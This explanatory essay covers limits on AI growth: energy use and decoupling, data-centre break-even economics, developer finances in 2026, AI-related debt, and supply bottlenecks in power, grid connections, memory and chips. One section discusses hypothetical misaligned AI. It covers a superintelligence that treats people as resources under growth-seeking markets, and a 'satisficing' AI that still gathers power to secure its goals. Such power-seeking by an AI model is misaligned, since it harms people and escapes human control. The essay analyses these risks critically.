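Optimists have a good precedent in the efficiency of data centres. Wiesner and colleagues report that the computing done in data centres grew by 550% between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use grew by about 6%. Energy per unit of computing therefore fell by about 84%. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) gives a less favourable comparison, with workloads up by 340% and energy use up by 20% to 70%. Both comparisons show what economists call relative decoupling, in which resource use grows more slowly than activity, but not absolute decoupling, in which resource use falls while activity grows.

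Data centres' electricity use has since risen quickly. Wiesner and colleagues put it at about 205 terawatt-hours in 2018, and He and colleagues cite 415 for 2024. The two estimates may not cover the same things, but the second is about twice the first.

Wiesner and colleagues argue that efficiency used to keep up because demand eventually levelled off, as people have only so many hours to watch videos. A reasoning model, though, gives better answers the more computing it does, so its users can always use efficiency gains for more reasoning. Wiesner and colleagues also think the easy energy savings are gone. The largest data centres already draw only about 1.1 watts for every watt that reaches the computers, so removing all the remaining overhead would save just 9%.

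The claim that demand is "virtually unbounded" goes too far, because customers stop paying for more reasoning once a slightly better answer isn't worth the price. But the argument only needs demand to grow faster than efficiency for the next decade or so, and recent growth in electricity use fits that.

Emissions are easier to decouple from growth than electricity use is, because a company can buy cleaner power. Google used 27% more electricity in 2024, while its data centres' energy emissions fell by 12%. ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals “Getting Harder”* reports that in 2025 the company's electricity use rose by 37%, while emissions from its own operations and purchased energy fell by 2%. But emissions from its suppliers and other indirect sources rose significantly, largely because of its AI building programme. Google estimates that its 2025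 footprint would have been five times as large without clean-energy contracts and greater efficiency, according to Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals*.

AI could also help other people use fewer resources. Google (2026) estimates that nine of its products, including thermostats and route planning, helped customers and cities avoid 41 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2025. This figure depends on the company's own estimate of what emissions would have been without the products, which is hard to check.

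O'Neill and colleagues respond to this case by saying that, although over 80% of studies describe AI's environmental effects as positive, most of these look at one application and leave out effects on the wider economy. They also worry about the scale of growth, since some forecasters expect AI to make the economy grow explosively. If output grew by 20% a year, resource use per unit of output would have to fall by about 17% a year just to keep total use constant.

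Their third answer is that the obstacles are political and economic, not technological. They argue that renewable power is already cheaper than fossil fuels, yet governments and companies keep burning fossil fuels. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects new inventions alone to solve climate change. But the same obstacles make the remedy they propose less likely, because governments that will not phase out coal may not cap the energy that AI uses.

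### Why a growth-seeking economy might make AI more dangerous

In AI research, "the alignment problem" is the difficulty of making AI systems act as people intend and in line with human values. O'Neill and colleagues argue that there is also an economic alignment problem. In their view, an economy that pursues growth at the expense of wellbeing and the environment is unlikely to produce AI that respects either.

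Competition for profit and market share gives companies a reason to release models quickly and spend less time on safety. O'Neill and colleagues therefore want to turn the core AI labs into non-profit organisations, or to move development into an international institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory. The first option proved difficult for OpenAI, which began as a non-profit in 2015 but created a profit-seeking arm in 2019 to raise money for compute. A believer in economic alignment could reasonably reply that OpenAI changed because a growth-seeking economy pushes non-profits to seek profit.

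Their other reason is that developers in such an economy would be training AI to pursue endless growth, and a superintelligent system might then treat people as resources. This step is weak because developers train models to predict text, follow instructions and complete tasks, none of which is the same as raising GDP. The argument also lacks an explanation of how a machine would come to adopt an economy's goal.

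An earlier paper offers an explanation. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, imagines that programmers have already solved the technical alignment problem, and that superintelligence arrives in an economy where governments leave almost everything to markets. Firms that keep more of their earnings can invest more and outgrow their rivals. Over time the market selects for firms that pursue growth, whatever goals their programmers chose. Pueyo writes a firm's retained earnings as

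RE = F − wL − (i + δ)K − g

where F is output, wL is wages, iK is what owners and lenders receive, δK is wear on machines and buildings, and g is tax. Everything subtracted is a cost that competition pushes down. Wages fall to the minimum people need to survive and work, or to nothing if machines are cheaper.

Payments to owners disappear too, because a firm with no human owners to pay can reinvest everything and outgrow one that pays dividends. The firms end up producing mainly for one another, and even the rich lose out. Pueyo draws some hope from this, since it gives powerful people a reason to support degrowth, a planned reduction in production and consumption that puts wellbeing first.

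The thought experiment shows that aligning each machine with its owner may not be enough to protect people. It doesn't show that this future is likely, because Pueyo assumes that politics puts almost no constraints on markets. Governments do tax companies, break up monopolies and set minimum wages. Pueyo doubts they could keep this up against automated firms, but also admits it is unclear whether firms that each maximise their own growth would maximise the growth of the whole economy. If they would not, selection among firms might not lead to ecological overshoot.

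### Enough instead of more

O'Neill and colleagues would replace optimising with satisficing, which means meeting a threshold for each of several goals without pushing any one goal to an extreme. Suppose one plan scores 95 for income and 35 for clean water, and another scores 60 for each. The first plan has the higher total, 130 to 120, so an optimiser who adds up the scores would choose it. If the minimum for each is 50, a satisficer would reject it because extra income can't make up for a lack of water.

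O'Neill and colleagues hope that an AI that aims for "enough" would also be safer, since it would have less reason to take over everything. This may help less than they hope, because a system that has to guarantee it reaches a threshold can always try to raise its chance of success from 99% to 99.9%, and gathering more power is one way to do so. They also don't say how developers could train a model to have this goal.

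The Doughnut, a framework by the economist Kate Raworth, has two sets of thresholds. The inner ring marks what people need, such as health, education and work. The outer ring consists of the planetary boundaries, and humanity should aim for the space between the two. Raworth calls the outer ring the "ecological ceiling", although the boundaries are warning lines rather than hard limits. *Modelling the Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries with frugal machine learning* (2025) describes economic models for testing policies against both sets of thresholds instead of maximising GDP.

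O'Neill and colleagues apply the Doughnut to a hypothetical future with more AI. In this scenario, health, education, energy access and connectivity improve, while employment, equality and social cohesion get worse. AI eases the pressure on land and reduces nutrient pollution, but adds to climate change and water use. The framework shows these trade-offs but doesn't resolve them. A strict reading would rule out any AI that adds to emissions, because the climate boundary has already been crossed and better health can't compensate. If the framework is read more loosely, such AI would be acceptable as long as other sectors cut their emissions by more than AI adds, but someone would then have to decide what share of total emissions to allow for AI.

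A resource cap would turn such a decision into a rule. Wiesner and colleagues suggest limiting the total energy available to data centres, or giving people and institutions compute budgets. In the earlier example, a cap of 100 megawatt-hours would let people ask twice as many questions after the improvement but not three times as many. Rebound could use up the saving, but backfire would be impossible where the cap applies. If only one country had a cap, companies could build elsewhere.

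The alternative is a Pigouvian tax, which charges users for the environmental damage they cause. Users decide which uses are worth the cost, but total use can still grow if they are willing to pay. Wiesner and colleagues would also consider restricting the most demanding models to purposes such as cancer research, and not allowing them for advertising or holiday planning. Officials would then have to judge which uses are worthwhile.

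An energy cap would do much less for safety than for the environment. If the smallest model able to solve a given problem kept halving in size every three months, and energy use fell in proportion, the same electricity would run sixteen times as many such models after a year. This may be why O'Neill and colleagues don't rely on caps alone. They adopt Illich's idea of tools that people can control, and want developers to favour specialised systems that help people solve problems over agents that make decisions for them.

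## Can AI earn enough to pay for its own growth?

Companies pay for chips and data centres long before customers pay to use them. Investors put up the money in the meantime and expect it back with a profit. According to the economic argument for limits, AI growth will stop when investors no longer expect that profit, even if chips and electricity are still for sale. Money is then the scarce resource. Its supply depends on what people believe about the future and can shrink much faster than the supply of power. Axios writes that markets could flip "from manic to depressive".

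People who call the AI boom a bubble go further, arguing that the profits will not come and that a crash is inevitable. In a bubble, buyers pay more for an asset than its earnings could justify because they expect to sell it for even more. To judge either claim, we need to know how much AI has to earn.

### The break-even calculation

Buying a data centre is a bit like taking out a mortgage. The owner has to repay the cost, with a return for investors, before the equipment wears out or becomes obsolete. If the equipment lasts *n* years and investors want a yearly return *r* (the cost of capital), the equal yearly payment on each dollar is the annuity factor:

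a = r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

The owner also has to pay for electricity, repairs and staff. The gross margin before depreciation, *m*, is the share of revenue left after these running costs but before any charge for the equipment wearing out. The annuity factor already covers that wear, so a margin after depreciation would count it twice. For spending *S*,

yearly revenue needed = S × a / m

At a 10% cost of capital, $500 billion of spending with a five-year life has an annuity factor of 0.264, so investors would need about $132 billion a year. At a 60% margin, that would require about $220 billion in annual revenue. With a three-year life, the annuity factor rises to 0.402 and the revenue needed to about $335 billion.

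| Case, for $500 billion of spending | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|
| Five-year life, 10% cost of capital, 60% margin | $220 billion |
| Three-year life | $335 billion |
| Six-year life | $191 billion |
| 15% cost of capital | $249 billion |
| 40% margin | $330 billion |

The margin and the life of the equipment matter more here than the cost of capital. Google expects its servers and networking equipment to last six years, according to a company statement that Fitzgerald (2026) quotes in *Follow the CAPEX*, a tally of what big technology companies spend on equipment and buildings. It expects its buildings, which made up about 35% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, to last seven to 40 years. If 35% of the $500 billion lasted twenty years and the rest six, the revenue needed would fall to about $159 billion.

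But a chip can become unprofitable before it breaks. If newer chips do the same work more cheaply, customers will pay less for time on the old ones. If the revenue from a five-year-old design fell by 30% every year after purchase, the equipment would have to bring in about $370 billion in its first year to repay $500 billion.

All these figures are for a single year's purchases. If companies spent $500 billion every year on equipment that lasted five years, they would soon be running five generations of it and would need to earn about $1.1 trillion a year. If the equipment lasted three years, they would need almost as much, about $1 trillion a year, but would have only three generations of equipment to earn it with.

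### Spending and revenue in 2026

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on equipment and buildings in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald puts their planned spending for the whole year at $720 billion to $740 billion, nearly three times the level of two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). Some of this spending, such as that on Amazon's warehouses, has little to do with AI. For all of it to pay for itself under the assumptions of the first example, the 2026 purchases alone would need to bring in about $320 billion of revenue a year.

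The two best-known developers earned about $27 billion between them in the third quarter.

| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth from the previous quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
| Adjusted operating result | profit of about $2.5 billion | loss of $10.9 billion |
| The same, as a share of revenue | 15% | −109% |

"Adjusted" results exclude share-based pay, and Anthropic's also exclude some charitable contributions. OpenAI's share-based pay came to another $2.6 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report citing the Wall Street Journal.

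At the third quarter's pace, the two companies would earn about $108 billion a year. Other companies sell AI too. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year and Microsoft's Azure cloud grew by 48%. But part of that cloud revenue is rent that AI developers pay out of their own revenue or their investors' money, so adding cloud revenue to developers' revenue would count some dollars twice.

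The $500 billion revenue gap that Bhardwaj and colleagues cite comes from a 2024 estimate by David Cahn, an investor at the venture capital firm Sequoia. Cahn doubled the yearly spending on Nvidia's chips to cover the rest of the data centre, doubled it again to allow for a 50% margin, and subtracted the roughly $100 billion that the industry might plausibly earn.

Both sides of that comparison are now out of date. Anthropic and OpenAI alone earn revenue at a higher rate than Cahn assumed for the whole industry. Anthropic's quarterly revenue was only $1.4 billion a year earlier. But spending has grown too. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four large companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, and recovering that would take about $110 billion of revenue a year under the five-year assumptions. The two developers now earn about that much, but part of the 2024 equipment's life is over, and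 spending for 2026 is nearly three times as large as in 2024.

### What Anthropic's filing shows

Anthropic's stock market filing of 26 October 2026 gave outsiders their first detailed look at the accounts of a frontier developer. The company lost $80.7 billion in the first half of the year on revenue of $16.3 billion. But $72.4 billion of the loss was an accounting charge, as Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. The charge arose because Anthropic had issued convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares, and these became more valuable as investors grew more optimistic about the company.

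The operating loss, which leaves out this charge, was $693 million. Anthropic still had about $3.45 billion of free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and buying equipment, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). It bought very little equipment, though, because it rents most of its computers. At the end of 2025 it earned about 70 cents for every dollar it spent on compute, and by the second quarter of 2026 it earned just over two dollars.

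Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second, according to an amended filing on 2 November. It attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

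These results count against the claim that frontier AI cannot cover its costs, since Anthropic more or less covers its operating costs while still growing very fast. They do not show whether it can pay for the next stage of growth. Anthropic has signed about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Spread evenly over two decades, this would be about $45 billion a year, less than the $68 billion a year it currently earns. But Anthropic also has other costs, and the payments may be uneven. Tully calculates that Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of the $630 billion in contracts that the October filing described in detail, so it would have to pay for that capacity even if its customers left.

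Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts cost the company about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters. Revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, although 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue more than fourfold in a year.

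Investors in Anthropic are paying for much more revenue growth. PitchBook (2026), an investment data firm, estimated that a valuation of $965 billion would require Anthropic to have revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, five to seven times its current rate, with a gross margin of 40% to 50%. PitchBook puts the second-quarter margin at about 44%, so the margin looks achievable and the main doubt is revenue. This margin already subtracts compute costs, so it should not be used in the break-even formula above. By October, Tully was reporting an expected valuation of about twice the $965 billion.

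OpenAI is further from breaking even. It lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, compared with about $1.50 in the second, but its total loss still grew by $800 million. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October the company put its annualised revenue (the current pace extended over a year) at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. An error of that size matters because lenders rely heavily on developers' own figures when they decide whether to keep lending.

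### Debt and the Bank of England's warning

Until recently, the largest technology companies could pay for data centres out of their profits from advertising, software and online shopping, but this is getting harder. Fitzgerald finds that the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft fell from about $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to about $62 billion in the year to September 2026. Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the latest quarter, so they had to use savings or raise money.

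A growing share of the money comes from lenders. The Bank of England expects large technology companies to issue at least $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, which would be about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar. The Bank also counted leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup loans, and estimated a potential exposure of slightly more than $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). This is the amount the companies might have to pay, not a forecast of losses, because much of it would buy things they want.

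The Bank of England called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" in its November report. In a simplified case of circular financing, a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends that money renting the cloud company's computers. The cloud company then records $10 billion of sales, although no outside customer has paid anything. Amazon and Google, for example, own stakes in Anthropic, which has committed about $121 billion to Google's cloud.

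Such a deal can be sensible, because the cloud company gains a tenant and a valuable investment if the developer later finds enough customers. But if the developer doesn't find them, the cloud company loses both at once, and its lenders may suffer too. This is why the Bank thinks stress in one part of the financial system is increasingly likely to spread to another.

The Bank also warned that share prices look stretched on some measures even after large falls, according to 信報財經新聞's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026), a Hong Kong news report. It said they depend heavily on technology companies making the profits that markets expect from AI. But it also found that AI investment had supported global growth and that the British financial system had coped well with recent market swings, and it did not predict a crash.

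According to the Bank, AI investment may be pushing up interest rates around the world by adding to the demand for capital. Higher rates would raise the break-even point only modestly. In the earlier example, raising the cost of capital from 10% to 15% adds $29 billion to the revenue needed, while shortening the equipment's life from five years to three adds $115 billion. Higher rates would do more harm to a company that has to refinance its debt before its revenue arrives.

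### Can rich companies and governments keep paying?

Critics of the economic argument point out that a technology can lose money for a long time if its backers are rich and patient. At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI would lose about $44 billion a year, not counting share-based pay. That is about 6% of what the four large companies plan to spend on equipment and buildings in 2026, so any of them could absorb that loss for years.

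Investors are also still willing to fund AI companies. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, while American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

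Governments do not need to make a profit from AI. The United States never expected the Apollo programme to earn back its cost, and a government that saw AI as essential to its security could pay for it on the same terms. This would be easier for one advanced project than for the whole industry. The Bank of England notes that government debt keeps rising relative to GDP, and that borrowing costs in several rich countries are near their highest in two decades.

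Patient money is a good reason to doubt that losses will stop AI soon, but a much weaker one if spending has to keep growing at its recent pace. If the four companies' spending rose by 84% a year from about $730 billion in 2026, it would reach about $4.5 trillion in 2029, close to Germany's yearly output. No company could cover that with profits from an older business, so the money would have to come from AI revenue or from investors who expected that revenue.

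### What would a crash leave behind?

A crash could ruin investors and still leave the technology in use. British railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, but the railway network more than doubled in length in that time because companies finished many of the lines they had started. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. Many internet and telecoms companies failed, and their fibre-optic cables later carried traffic for the companies that survived.

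The break-even formula helps to explain this. The price of a data centre matters to someone deciding whether to build it, but once it exists, its owner will usually keep it running as long as revenue covers the running costs. If the owner goes bankrupt, a buyer might pay $150 billion for equipment that cost $500 billion. If the equipment had five years of use left, the buyer would need about $66 billion of revenue a year to break even, instead of $220 billion, and could charge customers much less.

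The comparison with railways is weak because many AI chips will be obsolete in a few years, while a railway embankment or a glass fibre can stay usable for decades until demand catches up. If demand took ten years to recover, most of the servers from 2026 would be worthless. The buildings, power connections, research methods and trained models would last longer. The models are files that anyone with suitable computers can keep running.

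A crash would therefore be unlikely to take existing AI away, but it could still slow the development of better systems, because lenders would become cautious and developers would order fewer chips. Railway building in Britain slumped for several years once companies had finished the lines already under way. AI may both go through a crash and transform the economy, as railways and the internet did.

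### Do falling costs solve the problem?

Falling costs are probably the best reason to doubt that today's losses will last. Meta says its Muse AI is very expensive to run now, but expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which would make it profitable once revenue is large enough. If a service charges $100 and costs $80 to run, its margin is 20%. If the running cost falls tenfold, to $8, the margin rises to 92%. With that higher margin, the formula's estimate of the revenue needed to repay $500 billion would fall from about $660 billion a year to about $143 billion.

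That works only if the company can keep charging $100. When several companies sell similar models, each can use lower costs to undercut the others, and customers get much of the benefit. Anthropic's $600 million of price cuts and discounts is a small example. Revenue then depends on how much more people buy. Demirer and colleagues estimate a price elasticity just above one, which implies that a price cut brings in enough extra use to keep revenue about the same or raise it slightly. A developer could then serve ten times as many requests without earning much more.

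Revenue could grow by more than short-run estimates suggest if cheaper models can take over work that companies now pay people to do. In September 2026, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 in yearly revenue, up from 950 a year earlier, so businesses are finding new uses they consider worth paying for.

Faster progress also makes existing equipment lose value sooner. If a new chip does the same work for half the cost, last year's chips have to compete with it on price. A company could gain from a higher margin while the useful life of its servers fell from five years to three. In the original example, the margin would have to rise from 60% to about 91% to make up for the shorter life.

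### What would show that economics binds?

The clearest sign that economics is limiting AI development would be a fall in the four large companies' combined spending over two or more quarters, while chips and power were available, because managers or lenders no longer expected the investment to pay off. Rental prices for computers should also fall, and some machines should stand idle. At a single developer, the equivalent would be cancelling a training run because it couldn't raise the money. A loss at one company or a fall in share prices does not show that economics is limiting development, because developers may carry on as before.

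The reason for a spending cut affects what it implies about demand. In October, Microsoft lowered its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion, but it blamed other companies for delivering capacity late, and its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. This suggests a bottleneck in construction or equipment, and is slight evidence against the idea that weak demand is the problem.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, provides a better test of whether investors can restrain spending. Its shares fell by almost 13% in one day in October, reducing its market value by $500 billion, after disappointing results and slower growth in its search business. The company still kept its plan to spend $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026 and expects to spend significantly more in 2027. If it cuts the 2027 plan because of weak returns, the evidence for the economic argument will be much stronger than it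 is now.

The need for money has already changed how OpenAI earns revenue. The company began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called advertising a "last resort". As of December 2026, however, the need for money had not yet reduced total spending across the industry.

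## How much do energy, land and supply chains slow AI down?

When Microsoft lowered its spending plan in October 2026, it blamed late deliveries, and it still had more customers than it could serve. Besides money, a working data centre needs electricity, a grid connection, land, cooling and chips, and a shortage of one can leave the others idle. How much a shortage matters depends on how long it takes to produce more and whether developers can manage with less in the meantime.

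Most of the things an AI data center depends on take longer than the building itself. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth through satellite images, permits and sales data, reports in *AI data centers* that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

| Input | Typical time to get more of it |
|---|---|
| Large data centre | Under two years |
| Memory or chip factory | About two years |
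| Transformer | Two to three years |
| Gas turbine | About five years |
| Grid connection | Five to ten years in many places |

Where the wait for a grid connection is five years, a developer who applied for one on the day construction began would finish the building at least three years before it could draw power from the grid.

### Electricity generation

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. In its November 2026 outlook it projected about 1,000 terawatt-hours for 2030, as reported by Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. A year has 8,760 hours, so these totals correspond to an average power of about 55 gigawatts in 2025 and 114 gigawatts in 2030. The yearly growth rate is

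(1,000 / 485)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 16%

These totals cover all data-centre work, including email, banking and video. Electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030, which works out at growth of about 25% a year.

The International Energy Agency's (IEA) forecast of data-centre electricity use in 2030 has changed little, even though investment has risen sharply. According to *The IEA Weighs in*, the agency projected 945 terawatt-hours in 2025 and 950 in its next report, and the November figure is only about 6% higher than the first. The IEA says bottlenecks have made faster growth less likely in the near term. This is some evidence that physical limits are slowing growth, but it rests on a forecaster's judgement rather than a measurement.

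The world can probably generate enough electricity for data centres, which would use only about 3% of the global supply in 2030 and account for less than a tenth of the growth in demand expected by then. The difficulty is that developers want a lot of power in a few places, and soon. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the IEA counts 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. That is roughly Britain's peak demand, according to a Chinese news report, *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (东方财富网, 2026). In some of the main growth markets, the planned data centres would together need more power than all customers there now use at peak.

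Gas-fired power stations can run day and night, but turbine makers have long backlogs of orders. Turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025. Many American developers hope to avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating electricity from gas on their own sites, and about a fifth of these projects have started clearing land or building.

On-site gas is an expensive way to get around the problem. When a power station on a grid breaks down, others can cover for it, but a site on its own has to keep spare generators. The load from AI servers is also unusually volatile and can repeatedly swing by more than half its rated level within a second. The IEA calculates that a site needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand. A 1,000-megawatt data centre would therefore need 1,300 to 1,700 megawatts of generators, and its operator would have to buy the turbines from the same factories as everyone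 else.

The agency expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030. Even if all of it ran constantly, it would cover between a quarter and a half of the 59-gigawatt rise in average use.

### Grid connections

Connecting a large customer to the grid takes years because the grid operator has to study how the extra load would affect the network, and often has to build new lines and substations. In December 2024, large customers in Texas, about three-quarters of them data centres, were waiting for 63 gigawatts of connections. By January 2026 the total was more than 230 gigawatts. The record demand from all the homes and businesses in Texas is 85 gigawatts.

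Developers will never build many of the projects waiting for a grid connection. Many are at an early stage, and applying costs little compared with building, so the queue is a poor forecast of demand. It still causes delay, because the grid operator has to spend time on weak applications as well as strong ones. Some operators now ask for larger deposits or connect projects in the order they are ready.

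A developer can also accept a flexible connection, which lets the grid operator cut the supply when the grid is under strain. Engineers size a grid for its busiest hours, so it usually has spare capacity at other times. A 100-megawatt site would need 400 megawatt-hours of stored energy to keep working through a four-hour cut. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030, partly to smooth swings in their load, and these could also help during cuts.

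The biggest developers have kept breaking records for data-centre power despite slow connections. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, at about 946 megawatts of IT power, the power available to the computers. By November, Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site had overtaken it, with about 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. If Colossus 2 ran at full power all year, its computers would use about 8.3 terawatt-hours, or 1.7% of what all data centres used in 2025.

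### Land, local consent and water

Data centres need little land compared with farms or cities, but developers are short of sites that have a power supply nearby and where neighbours or officials will let them build. Satellite images of Inner Mongolia show data centres standing where villages were demolished. American developers usually have to persuade a local council before they can build, and residents can campaign against them or go to court.

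Data Center Watch, a project that tracks this opposition, counted 20 American projects blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025, with an estimated investment of $98 billion. Advanced AI data centres cost about $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including their computers. If the $98 billion estimate also includes computers, it would pay for roughly 2 to 2.5 gigawatts. The IEA's projection implies that the average power used by all data centres will rise by about 12 gigawatts a year.

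Not every refusal is final, which reduces the effect of this opposition. The count combines projects that opponents stopped with projects they only delayed, and a company that one county turns away may build in the next. Singapore paused new data centres in 2019 and has since reopened applications. Meanwhile, neighbouring Malaysia has driven much of the growth in planned projects in South-East Asia.

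In 2026 the IEA described public acceptance of data centres as a growing problem, with communities worried about electricity prices and the environment. Opponents may also raise developers' costs without blocking projects, by pressing legislators to withdraw the tax incentives that at least 37 US states had for data centres in late 2025. Opposition would limit total construction much more if whole states or countries adopted moratoriums, because developers would have fewer places left to build.

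Water is also a local problem. Evaporating water is a cheap way to cool computers, and each litre absorbs about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat as it evaporates. A site that removed 100 megawatts of heat entirely this way would use about 3.6 million litres a day. A large river could easily supply that, but a town in a drought might not be able to spare it.

New reservoirs and pipelines take years to build, but developers seldom need to wait for them. They can build somewhere wetter or cooler, or cool the machines with air, which generally uses more electricity and so raises their electricity bill somewhat. These options don't help a town whose water a developer has already secured.

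### Chips, packaging and memory

An AI chip combines a piece of silicon that does the calculations with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold the data and deliver it quickly. Joining them is called advanced packaging. A shortage of packaging capacity limited production of the best chips in 2025, and by early 2026 memory was also in short supply.

Leading AI systems had less than 150 gigabytes of memory in 2023 and are due to have more than 1,000 by 2027. Making a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes about three times as much factory capacity as making one of ordinary memory. Memory prices rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while manufacturers' stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. Analysts estimate that HBM factories can support at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027.

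A tenfold rise in price is strong evidence of a shortage, because it means buyers are bidding against one another for what the factories can make. The high price also gives manufacturers a reason to build new factories, as Julian Simon would have predicted, and they are doing so. The IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

In the meantime, designers can get more computing power out of each chip. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that shipments of Google's TPU chips, supplied by Broadcom, rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000, but their total compute doubled because the newer chips were more powerful.

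Designers can also save the fastest memory for the work that needs it most. A language model answers a question in two stages. First it processes the whole question at once, which takes a lot of calculation for each piece of data it fetches from memory. Then it writes the answer one token at a time, reading its weights (the numbers it learned in training) from memory for each token. Slower memory hardly affects the first stage but greatly slows the second. Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, therefore makes one version of its Ascend 950 with more easily available memory for the first stage, and keeps its scarce HBM for another version.

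Supply chains can also fail suddenly. Qatar produced about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories use for cooling, until the 2026 conflict in the Middle East damaged its plants and disrupted shipping. Chip makers kept producing chips by using stockpiles and buying from other suppliers. They could not do so indefinitely, since no substitute works as well as helium in some steps of making advanced chips.

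### How compute grows faster than electricity

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew even faster. These rates are compatible with a 16% rise in electricity use because the figures measure different things.

| Quantity | Growth in one year |
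|---|---|
| Electricity used by all data centres, projected to 2030 | 1.16-fold |
| Electricity used by AI-focused data centres, projected to 2030 | 1.25-fold |
| Power of the largest AI data centre | 2.3-fold |
| Compute of AI chips sold | 2.5-fold |
| Compute of the largest AI data centre | 3.3-fold |
| Capacity to run agents | 4.6-fold |

Part of the difference arises because ordinary computing, which is growing slowly, used most of the electricity in 2025. While AI accounts for less than half of the total, its electricity use can grow several times as fast as the total.

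Newer chips also do more with the same power. The record for a single site's compute has doubled every seven months, while the record for power has doubled every ten, which suggests that compute per megawatt at the largest sites has been rising by about 43% a year. The next gains may be larger. Nvidia says its new Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the previous generation, Blackwell. If so, a developer who replaced the Blackwell chips in a 100-megawatt hall with Rubin chips would get 5.4 times the compute without using more power.

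The capacity to run agents grows even faster because it depends on more than calculation speed. Li compares the 4.6-fold increase in this capacity with a 2.6-fold increase in compute, so each unit of compute supported about 77% more agent work than a year earlier. Faster memory can explain this kind of gain, since a chip that spends much of its time waiting for data generates answers faster when the data arrive sooner. These figures exclude gains in algorithmic efficiency.

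Efficiency gains may not be enough to keep compute growing at its current pace over the next few years. If compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would be 98 times as large after five years. But if electricity for AI triples in that time, as the IEA expects, and compute per unit of electricity keeps rising by 43% a year, compute would grow only about 18-fold. Reaching 98-fold growth with that much electricity would require compute per unit of electricity to double every year.

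Nvidia might manage that with its newest chips, because a 5.4-fold gain every two years is about 2.3-fold a year. But data centres also run older chips, which lower the average. On these figures, electricity could slow the growth of compute considerably in the next few years and still allow an enormous increase.

### The chip controls as a test

The United States restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. China has plenty of electricity and builds data centres quickly, so the controls are a rough test of what happens when a country is short of chips but not power.

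A rough comparison with the United States suggests that chips hold China back more than power does. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts US data-centre capacity at 56 gigawatts and China's at over 24 gigawatts, or about 43% as much. But according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and only about 10% to China, or about a seventh as much. The comparison is rough because the capacity figures include ordinary computing and published estimates for China differ 15-fold.

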